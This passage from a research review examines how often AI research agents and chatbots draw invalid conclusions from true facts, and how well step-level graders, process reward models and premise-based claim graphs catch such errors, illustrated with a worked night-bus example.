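The percentages are also shares of failures, not of reports. If the 1,000 reports contained 2,000 failures in total, 4.31% would be about 86 cases of deficient rigor, which could be spread over 86 reports or concentrated in 30.

Four experts checked the labels by comparing their own judgments with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on reports by two of the systems. Agreement was high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for one system and 0.85 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these scores cover only DEFT's three broad categories: reasoning, retrieval and generation. Deficient rigor and fabrication both come under generation, so the model could have mislabeled one as the other without lowering the score.

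### Agents that rediscover published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting inference errors because the agents do their own experiments, so a bad experiment can be separated from a bad conclusion. Four agents received the research questions from 30 published papers on language models, but not the papers' methods or results, and each agent attempted each question three times. A language model compared the agents' conclusions with the published findings. For each mismatch, a model read the agent's log and proposed a cause, which the researchers reviewed.

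One of the causes is *analysis failure*, in which the agent ran the right experiment but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. This is almost the definition of an inference error. For example, one question was how a model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant document in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the document is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. One agent concluded that accuracy drops in later positions, which was labeled an analysis failure because the agent had overlooked a slight recovery at the end.

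This label may sometimes be too harsh. In one run of the same task that the paper describes, accuracy was 42.7% for the middle positions and 45.1% for the late ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent with these results would be right not to claim that accuracy recovered in the late positions.

In other ways the category is too narrow. The labelling model had to check for a planning error first and consider analysis failure only afterwards, so an agent that ran the wrong experiment and then misread the results would count as a planning failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and conclusion forming together account for most of the errors, but we can't tell from this how common bad conclusions are by themselves.

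They give exact figures for one kind of inference error, *overgeneralized* claims, which go beyond the evidence. These are the shares among claims that did not match the published findings:

| Agent | Model | Overgeneralized | Contradicted the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4.7% | 70.9% |
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 5.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 65.5% |

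About 48% of Claude Code's claims failed to match, so overgeneralized claims made up roughly 6% of everything it concluded (0.48 × 12.7%).

Some of the contradictory claims may also be inference errors, but others aren't. One agent changed only the stated race of patients in otherwise identical clinical summaries and found no reliable difference in the hospital costs that GPT-3.5 predicted, whereas the published study had found racial differences. This case was labeled a planning error because the agent hadn't first removed other clues to race from the summaries. The agent's conclusion may well have followed from its results.

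The experiments ran mainly in August 2025, so newer agents may do better. The task also differs from ordinary report writing, since most reports combine other people's findings.

### Faults in the work behind an answer

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied the steps agents took to reach an answer. They ran three models in two agent systems on 465 questions, producing 2,790 records. They divided each record into *spans*, such as a search for one piece of information or a comparison of two candidates. Two language models proposed which spans contained errors, and two experts from a pool of seven checked the proposals and added any spans with errors that the models had missed. Each of the seven experts spent more than 300 hours on this.

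Of the records, 1,890 (67.7%) had at least one span containing an error. That is much higher than the figures from FIRE-Bench, but the definition is much broader. A span counts as an error if the agent adopts or relies on a mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature judgment that affects its answer. A misread date would count if the answer depended on it, even if every later step was valid. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count unless the agent later relied on them.

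Errors also occurred in 36.9% of the records with a correct final answer. Some of these agents presumably reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, but others may have relied on an unchecked fact that happened to be true.

The errors the experts identified fall into 18 types, most often a gap in the evidence. Errors were relatively rare in searching, given how much searching the agents did, and much more common when agents made decisions or wrote their final answers. We would expect inference errors at those two stages, but an agent could also commit itself to a false fact there. The questions also had short answers, so we can't infer much from the figures about how many bad conclusions would appear in a report of several pages.

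The study also suggests that error counts made by language models alone could be unreliable. When four models tried to find the error spans in 1,000 selected records without any special procedure, their F1 scores against the verified labels ranged from 22% to 34%.

### Forty answers about TikTok

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) studied errors of interpretation in a setting closer to everyday use. They collected 300 documents about the proposed TikTok ban in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases. They gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

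One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence. Twelve (30%) contained at least one *hallucination*, a plausible but unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT, 40% for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites a source for its statements.

The paper reports these as 6 of 15 responses for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but its methods section gives ChatGPT 10 responses, so the two counts are probably swapped. The paper's error totals support this. If Gemini had 6 bad responses with an average of 4 errors each, ChatGPT had 4 with 1.5 each, and NotebookLM had 2 with 3 each, the total is 36 errors. The paper classes five errors as "alarming" and gives their share as 14%, which matches 5 out of 36.

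A few of the errors were invented quotations, but most were overconfident interpretations of real documents. They took two main forms:

- The tools described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, for example by saying that an article was "written for a general audience".
- They turned someone's opinion into a fact. A senator's view of TikTok at a hearing became a plain statement about its dangers.

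Turning an opinion into a fact can be an inference error. It may be true that a senator called TikTok dangerous, but it doesn't follow that TikTok is dangerous unless we also accept that what the senator says about it is true. The comments about audiences are harder to classify, because a tool might have inferred the audience from an article's style or named one without any basis.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that the facts and names in such answers are probably accurate, and that journalists should pay more attention to the "connective tissue of interpretation, characterization, and attribution". They recommend checking who made each claim and whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic.

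This is good advice, but 30% is a poor estimate of how common bad interpretations are. The figure includes the invented quotations, and it comes from one person's labels on a single subject. Even if the 40 responses were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Hagar and colleagues say their sample can't establish precise error rates.

### Why these figures don't make a range

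| Study | Figure | Share of what? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 4.31% | Failures in reports | Includes vague or impractical writing |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | 0–12.7% | Claims that didn't match a published finding | Covers only overgeneralization |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | 67.7% | Records of agents' work | Includes false and unchecked facts |
| Hagar and colleagues | 30% | Responses | Includes invented quotations |

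These figures range from 0% to 67.7%, but they measure different things in different units, so they can't be combined into a range for the share of reports that contain an inference error. The true rate could differ from most of them. Longer texts also have more opportunities for error. If 5% of conclusions were invalid and errors were independent, a report with twenty conclusions would have a 64% chance of containing at least one invalid conclusion (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

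A better count would start with a random sample of the reports people actually request. Annotators would first check the facts and exclude any conclusion that relied on a false one. Two people would then separately judge whether each remaining conclusion followed, using written criteria because these greatly improved agreement among Zhao and colleagues' annotators. The count would give the share of conclusions that don't follow and the share of reports that contain one, with a separate category for cases where reasonable people disagree.

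### Belief bias

Hagar and colleagues warn that errors of interpretation are harder to spot than wrong names or dates because they sound plausible, but the team didn't test this on readers. Since long before chatbots, psychologists have studied a similar problem called *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

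In the best-known experiments, reported in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), people judged whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. In one argument, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could also be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

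Another argument has the same form: no millionaires are hard workers, and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich. Here the conclusion is absurd, so it is easy to see that something is wrong.

These are the shares of arguments that people accepted, averaged over three experiments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
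| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, so they paid some attention to logic. But the difference was 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and only 18 for believable ones. They seem to have examined an argument more critically when they doubted its conclusion.

Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. In *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that a believable conclusion makes people readier to answer "valid", without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Under either explanation, people reading a report would accept more bad arguments when the conclusions are plausible.

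Belief bias may lead readers to accept the claim that the night buses cut road injuries, because they can easily imagine people taking the bus home instead of driving drunk. Children in the town also grew taller after March 2023, but nobody would accept an argument of the same form that credited the buses with their growth.

We can't apply the 71% directly to readers of reports. The participants knew they were judging logic, whereas someone reading about buses probably wants to know whether the buses worked, and so might read less carefully. But a resident of the town might reject the conclusion because they remember the new speed limit, which is a good reason that logical skill alone wouldn't provide.

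### Does help with checking make a difference?

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Some workers read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and others read an explanation by ChatGPT. The two groups were similarly accurate, and the workers who read explanations were faster, but they tended to trust the explanations even when these were wrong.

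The researchers then had the model argue both for and against a claim. Reading both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they were no more accurate than people who read the retrieved passages. Giving people the passages and an explanation was no better than giving them the passages alone.

More recent experiments also suggest that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

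*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 people who used a model's responses to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong responses. People relied less on wrong responses that came with sources or with explanations that contained inconsistencies.

Most of this help concerned facts. A Wikipedia passage can confirm when the night buses started, but it won't show a reader that two districts of different sizes need different weights in an average. An explanation can describe how the facts lead to the conclusion, but it may repeat the original mistake in more detail. For example, "The rates are 30% and 10%, so on average 20% of residents ride" is easy to follow, but the 20% figure is wrong because it gives both districts equal weight.

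The inconsistencies in the experiment by Kim and colleagues are the closest thing to a test of whether people notice an invalid inference. But people can spot an inconsistency by seeing that two statements conflict. None of the nine facts about the night buses conflict, so a reader has to notice that they don't support the conclusion.

None of these three experiments separately measured how often people miss an invalid conclusion drawn from true facts. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by showing people short answers based on true facts, such as the two populations and the two rates of bus use. Half of the answers would conclude that 14% of residents ride, and half that 20% do. One group would see a source beside each fact, another would see the warrant beside each conclusion, and a third would see neither.

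For the 20% figure, the warrant might be "This assumes that a town's rate is the average of its districts' rates." The test could also show whether citing sources sometimes misleads readers. A reader who sees nine well-sourced facts might reasonably but wrongly assume that someone has checked the conclusion too.

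## What does grading each reasoning step catch?

A claim-by-claim check compares every statement with a source, even a conclusion that no source contains. In *step-level grading*, a person or a model grades the answer one *reasoning step* at a time. A step either introduces a fact or draws a conclusion from earlier statements, and the grader checks whether each conclusion follows from those statements. The claim that 20% of residents ride the night buses would fail because it ignores the sizes of the two districts, whether or not anyone had published a figure.

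Most research on grading each reasoning step concerns mathematics, where solutions already come as a series of short lines. Less is known about how well it works on other subjects, and very little about how well it works on ordinary prose.

### Training a process reward model

A *process reward model* scores each step for correctness, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer is right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to mathematics problems with one step per line. People then labelled each step *positive* if it was correct and reasonable, *negative* if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and *neutral* if it was doubtful, such as a step that was subtly misleading.

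The resulting collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions reached a wrong answer but received high scores from an earlier version of the grader, so they gave the grader examples of mistakes it had missed. Labellers stopped at the first step they marked as negative.

During training, the model reads a solution up to the end of a step and predicts the label a person gave that step. For a new solution, each step's score is the model's estimate of the probability that the step would get a positive label.

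A rule then combines the step scores, for example by taking their minimum or their product. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.36. The product represents the probability that every step is correct, and it falls as a solution gets longer. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a minimum of 0.97 but a product of 0.54.

Padding an answer with true facts raises its factual precision but can't raise its score under either rule. Suppose a grader gave each of the nine facts in the night-bus answer 0.99 and each of the three bad conclusions 0.2. The minimum would be 0.2 and the product less than 0.01. Adding more true facts at 0.99 would leave the minimum at 0.2 and lower the product further.

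Lightman and colleagues got their best results in choosing solutions to mathematics problems by multiplying the step scores and counting neutral steps as positive. In a report, counting neutral steps as positive would let through steps that are subtly misleading.

In a test on 500 problems, the grader had to choose the best of many solutions to each one. It chose correctly for 78.2% of the problems, more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote did. This shows that the grader can recognize good solutions, but not how often it can find the bad step in a flawed one.

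Labels from people are expensive, so later researchers looked for automatic ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes the method behind Math-Shepherd, a widely used collection of step labels. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, and a model finishes it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. Pisano and Navigli object that this measures how useful a step is, not whether it is correct. For example, a bad step would get a high score if the model often recovered from it.

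The method also needs a known answer, and there isn't one for whether the night buses have been a success. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so it doesn't rely on the final answer. But nobody could write the argument about road injuries as a formal proof.

### REVEAL: separate labels for facts and logic

REVEAL, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, is more relevant to long answers because its questions are about the world in general. They include yes-or-no questions, two-hop questions, questions about sport, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models answered them in short, separate sentences.

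Annotators first labelled each step as factual, logical or both. They compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. For logical steps, they assumed the stated facts were true and judged whether the step followed from the earlier ones. If a step contained both a fact and an inference, they judged each part as if the other were correct.

REVEAL is close to a direct test for invalid inferences between correct facts, except that it also counts bad logic when the facts are false.

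The main collection has 1,002 answers to 704 questions. The answers contain 3,360 steps, of which 1,250 are logical steps. Annotators judged 1,063 of the logical steps correct (85%), but the text of the paper gives 87.5% without explaining the difference. About 18.5% of the answers had at least one logically incorrect step.

Factual problems appeared to be much more common, since 77.3% of the answers had a step that the evidence did not fully support. But when the researchers examined 40 unsupported steps more closely, they found that 21 were factually correct, and that the retrieved paragraphs were often irrelevant or needed extra knowledge to interpret.

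Five annotators judged each step, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for facts, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers moved 224 answers, 18% of the total, to a separate collection because each had at least one step for which no three annotators chose the same label. The figures for correct logic therefore leave out the most disputed cases.

An analysis of 52 logical steps that people disagreed about found problems with calculations or units in 42%, unclear references in 31%, and an invalid inference in an earlier step in 29%. A step could have several problems. So even numerical steps can be hard to judge when they are part of a loose estimate.

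The researchers next tested how well models could do the same job. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps:

| Verifier | Facts | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |

Every verifier did worse on logic than on facts, by 6 to 41 points. The T5 classifier, which specializes in judging whether one text supports another, was the best at facts and the worst at logic. It scored 47.3 on logic, hardly better than the 44 or so that a program would get by calling every logical step correct.

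The other verifiers accepted incorrect steps too often. The paper reports F1 scores above 85% on correct logical steps but only about 33% to 47% on incorrect ones, though that range can't include PaLM 2-L, whose average is too high.

Grading each step helped when the task was to accept or reject a whole answer. GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it gave a single verdict, and 71.9 when it judged each step separately and rejected any answer in which it found a bad one. PaLM 2-L's score rose from 61.9 to 76.4. Some of this gain probably comes from the rejection rule, since about 80% of the answers were faulty and rejecting an answer for a single bad step leads to more rejections.

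All these models, including the ones that wrote the answers, date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between facts and logic may have narrowed since.

### Which kinds of bad step graders miss

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether some kinds of error are harder for graders to detect than others. They had GPT-4o add particular faults to correct mathematics solutions from PRM800K. The set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the changes.

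The score combines F1 on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets 50. These are the results for four of the faults, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B as the best process reward model and Gemini 2.0 Thinking as one of the two best general models:

| Fault | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary premise is missing | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| The argument is circular | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
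| One step contradicts another | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| A rule doesn't apply to this case | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

Two of these faults resemble the errors about the night buses. The argument that the buses cut injuries lacks a premise ruling out other causes. Averaging the two districts' rates applies a rule that doesn't fit this town. The models did much worse on missing premises than on rules that don't apply, although people found both kinds about equally easy. A grader might be more likely to catch the averaging error than the causal one. This is only a guess, because the test covers only mathematics and a model invented the errors.

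Many graders accepted nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of incorrect ones. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted 89.0% of correct steps and caught 49.8% of incorrect ones.

Song and colleagues also found that choosing good solutions and finding bad steps are different skills. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than guessing. Yet when it chose among eight solutions to each problem, it was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had scored 65.5 on PRMBench. The seven graders compared were within 2.4 points of each other at choosing solutions, so their order means little. But the result suggests that a grader can be useful for choosing solutions even if it is bad at finding errors, which is a reason for caution about the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported.

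### LSR-Ben: science and logic

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders outside mathematics. Its 3,595 solutions, written by 15 models, cover four sciences and five kinds of reasoning, including deduction, induction and abduction. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution. After they discussed any disagreements, all three agreed on 72% to 92% of the solutions, depending on the field.

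A grader had to identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as having none. Its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For example, a grader that finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores about 55% (2 × 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)).

Sun and colleagues tested 13 process reward models and 11 general models. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 37.4 over the nine fields, while the best general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 63.8. GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1, or 58.9 when it could reason at length first. Extra reasoning raised Gemini's score by less than a point.

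Almost two thirds of the errors in LSR-Ben are logical errors, which the paper defines as conclusions that do not follow from the available information. This is nearly the same as an inference error. The table shows the results for solutions whose first error was logical. It includes the grader from *VersaPRM* (2025), which was trained on several subjects instead of only mathematics. The last two columns are from the paper, and the first is the remainder.

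| Grader | Named the right step | Missed the error | Objected to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.8% | 56.4% | 16.8% |
| VersaPRM | 29.0% | 49.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5% | 16.5% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.6% | 22.8% | 25.6% |

Even the best grader identified the right step only about half the time. The process reward models usually failed by missing errors, while GPT-5.5 more often raised false alarms. A strict grader may still be useful if a person reviews the steps it flags, but in nearly half of these solutions GPT-5.5 would have pointed the reviewer to the wrong place.

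A grader that missed a bad step may still have rejected a later one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this is a general weakness of checking steps in order, because a bad step can look plausible until its consequences appear. Suppose the night-bus answer went on to say that 10,000 people ride, which is 20% of 50,000. A grader might accept the 20% but object to the 10,000, because the districts' own figures give 7,000 riders. The objection is reasonable but points to the wrong step, since the 10,000 was correctly calculated from the 20%. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose also checking whether each step is a sound basis for the next one.

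### Do graders trained on mathematics work elsewhere?

The scores on LSR-Ben suggest that they often don't. Sun and colleagues compared them with scores on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with the same task:

| Grader | Mathematics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |

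Gemini's score also fell, by about 20 points, so the science and logic problems may simply be harder to grade. But the two Qwen graders' scores fell by more than 40 points. Although VersaPRM was worse than both of them at mathematics, it nearly matched the larger one on science and logic with about a ninth as many parameters.

The difference was greatest in abduction, the kind of reasoning behind the claim about road injuries. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 8.5, VersaPRM 40.0 and Gemini 71.3. So a grader trained only on mathematics seems a poor choice for causal claims. But the test used logic questions, and the results could differ on real reports.

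Pisano and Navigli found a similar drop on MR-Ben, another set of solutions from several fields. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics, 23.5 in medicine and 19.0 in logic. They tried to improve such graders by training them on planning problems as well, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes to a target. Software can determine exactly whether an action is possible and whether it helps reach the goal, so it can label steps without people or sampled continuations. An impossible action gets 0, an optimal one gets 1, and three kinds of poor but possible action get scores in between.

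With about a million of these steps added, a Llama grader's average score outside mathematics rose from 25.9 to 35.7. Sun and colleagues found a smaller gain when they tested another of the planning-trained graders on LSR-Ben, where it averaged 28.8, compared with 26.5 for the grader it was based on.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and thought the planning data had made graders better at noticing invalid assumptions as well as ordinary slips, but they did not measure this separately. If they are right, the planning data would help with the ridership figure, which treats the districts as equal.

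Training on formal logic doesn't transfer much better to mathematics. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 examples of symbolic reasoning raised a grader's average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low.

Other studies are more encouraging. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that graders trained on mathematics were about as useful for generating code as graders trained on code. Lightman and colleagues tested their grader on recent American school exams. It chose correctly 80.0% of the time in chemistry and 86.7% in physics, compared with 68.9% and 77.8% for an outcome reward model.

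These results don't necessarily conflict with the low scores on LSR-Ben and MR-Ben. In the encouraging studies, the grader helped to select a good solution in subjects similar to mathematics, whereas LSR-Ben and MR-Ben required it to find the wrong step, often in subjects much less like mathematics. Checking a report for inference errors is more like what these benchmarks test. Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far their results would extend beyond mathematics.

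### Grading the night-bus answer

Suppose the chatbot's answer includes this passage: "The night buses have cut road injuries by a quarter since they began in March 2023, from 200 to 150. With 30% of residents riding in the north and 10% in the south, ridership stands at 20%."

Someone has to cut this into steps before anyone can grade it:

| Step | Type | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The night buses began in March 2023 | Fact | |
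| Injuries fell from 200 to 150 | Fact | |
| The buses cut injuries by a quarter | Conclusion | Not from these facts alone |
| 30% ride in the north and 10% in the south | Fact | |
| 20% of residents ride | Conclusion | No |

The first sentence gives its conclusion before the injury counts, so the table reorders it. Reports often put the conclusion first, but a process reward model usually scores each step from the text before it, so it would score the conclusion without the figures. Whoever splits the text into steps must also keep the causal claim, which a careless split could lose, as can happen in a claim-by-claim check.

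REVEAL avoided most of these problems because its answers came in separate sentences. Jacovi and colleagues warn that prose which mixes facts and inferences would be harder to check. Sun and colleagues needed a language model to divide their solutions again, because some had steps too short to make sense and others had long paragraphs with several inferences. This worked well, and the model altered the wording in fewer than 1% of cases. But these were worked solutions to set problems, which are probably easier to divide than a report.

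The passage also leaves out the step where the chatbot averaged the two rates. A grader could still reject the 20%, since the rates alone allow anything between 10% and 30%. Adding the step, "the town's rate is the average of its districts' rates", would make the fault easier to see.

Adding a missing step can also hide an error. Suppose someone adds "nothing else that affects road injuries changed" to the causal argument and labels it a fact. Under REVEAL's rules, the grader must assume it is true when judging the logic, so the causal conclusion might pass, leaving the speed limit to the fact-checker. It would be safer to follow Hitchcock by presenting the missing assumption as a warrant and having the grader judge whether it is acceptable.

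Graders usually stop at the first error, which suits a mathematics solution because each line tends to depend on the ones before. This works less well for the night-bus answer, where a grader that stopped at the claim about injuries would miss the unrelated error in the ridership figure.

Grading every step can also produce false alarms, and the chance of at least one rises with the number of steps. Gemini 2.0 Thinking marked 89.0% of correct steps on PRMBench as correct. If its mistakes were independent, an answer with ten correct steps would have only a 31% chance of raising no false alarms (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31), and a report with forty would have about a 1% chance.

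Finally, the grader must decide how much support is enough. A very strict grader would reject even a sensible forecast that about as many people will ride next year, because it could be false. A very lenient one would accept timing alone as enough evidence that the buses cut injuries by a quarter. In REVEAL, a logical step is correct if it "can be logically inferred from the previous steps", and the low agreement suggests that people apply this standard differently.

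For a process reward model, part of this decision is choosing a threshold. If the causal claim scores 0.6, it passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. Some of the graders that Sun and colleagues tested give only a number, so for each field they chose the threshold that gave the best score on 40 solutions people had already labelled. To do the same for reports on bus services, people would first have to label a set of such reports and agree on how much evidence a causal claim requires.

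## Does it help to record what each conclusion rests on?

Anyone who grades an answer step by step has to work out which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, and in a long report these may be several pages back. A *claim graph* records these dependencies by representing each claim as a point and drawing an arrow from each premise to the conclusion that rests on it.

The graph of the night-bus answer has twelve points, nine for facts and three for conclusions. Arrows run from the start date and the two injury counts to "the night buses cut road injuries by a quarter", from the two rates, 30% and 10%, to "20% of residents ride", and from the two facts about the company to "the night buses won a safety award". No arrows leave the two population figures.

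The unused populations are a clue to the numerical error, since nobody can calculate the town's rate without them. The graph gives no such clue to the other two errors, because an arrow shows what a conclusion rests on but not the warrant. Zhao and colleagues describe a report that named a policy as a cause and jumped directly to market growth. An arrow from the policy to the growth would accurately record that jump but not justify it.

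An arrow also doesn't mean the inference is sound. The graph-drawing prompt in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes an instruction to keep dependencies even if the reasoning is wrong. One of its examples wrongly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5) but keeps the arrow between the two expressions. A checker needs this convention because a graph with only sound arrows would leave out the errors the checker is looking for.

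### Checking a step against its premises alone

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, introduced PARC, which adds these arrows to solutions to math problems. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it. For example, the premises of "3,000 people in the north ride" are the north's population and its rate. Checking the figure requires both of these, but not the safety award.

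They tried two ways of finding premises. In one, a model reads the solution so far and lists all the premises of the next step. In the other, it decides separately whether each earlier step is a premise, which takes 45 questions for a ten-step solution. The second method was slower and usually less accurate, because the models often mistook a premise of a premise for a direct one.

These results are for the first method on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Recall is the share of real premises that the model listed, and precision is the share of listed premises that were real.

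| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 81.3% | 96.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5% | 67.4% | 59.7% | 55.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one does little harm.

Once a model has the premises, it checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and then checks its logic against only those premises. These checks leave out the rest of the solution because irrelevant text can distract a model. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to find premises by much the same method.

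### Accumulation errors

An *accumulation error* is a valid step with at least one wrong premise. If the bus answer then calculated 10,000 riders from its 20%, PARC would label the 20% as the original error and the 10,000 as an accumulation error. A person correcting the answer would then know to start with the 20%. But if the checker accepted the 20%, it would accept the 10,000 too.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026) labels such steps differently. A step that only repeats an earlier mistake can still count as correct, but a step that builds on it counts as wrong and is given the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a model reports a dog's bark that isn't in a recording and chooses an answer because of it, the choice is labelled as a mistake about what is in the recording, not as bad reasoning.

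To measure the effect of premises, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 607 solutions written by a small Llama model. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5.

Checking against premises alone raised average accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points for six of the seven models, depending on the model and the set of problems. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 2 to 6 points on three sets and lost 5 on MATH. For GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers, the paper also gives the accuracy for each kind of step:

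| Model and what it read | Correct steps | Original errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Most of the improvement is in accumulation errors, which a program finds by following the arrows from steps the model has already rejected. A model that read the whole solution got credit only if it labeled the step an accumulation error. An invalid inference between true facts would be an original error, and the gain on original errors was about 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. Original errors also include arithmetic mistakes, so the gain for invalid inferences alone could be larger or smaller.

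The method also seems to raise more false alarms. On MATH solutions with the right final answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%.

Errors that the researchers had GPT-4o insert were easier to find than natural ones. When GPT-4o used premises, it labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with natural errors. PRMBench also used inserted errors, so its scores may overstate how well models find natural ones.

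A yes-or-no verdict on whether a conclusion follows suits mathematics better than ordinary prose, where support comes in degrees. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) gives each conclusion a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it follows from the earlier claims. A low score means the conclusion may not follow, and the paper distinguishes this from the conclusion being false.

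### Removing a claim along with its conclusions

A program can delete doubtful claims instead of labelling bad ones. Mohri and Hashimoto did this in 2024 by judging each claim separately, which can leave gaps in the argument. In one solution about a straight line, their method deleted the second of two expressions for the slope but kept the next sentence, which began "Setting these equal".

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to prevent this. An answer has *coherent factuality* if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates this with a proof that √2 is irrational. The claim that p² is even follows from p² = 2q², so deleting the equation requires deleting the claim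 too.

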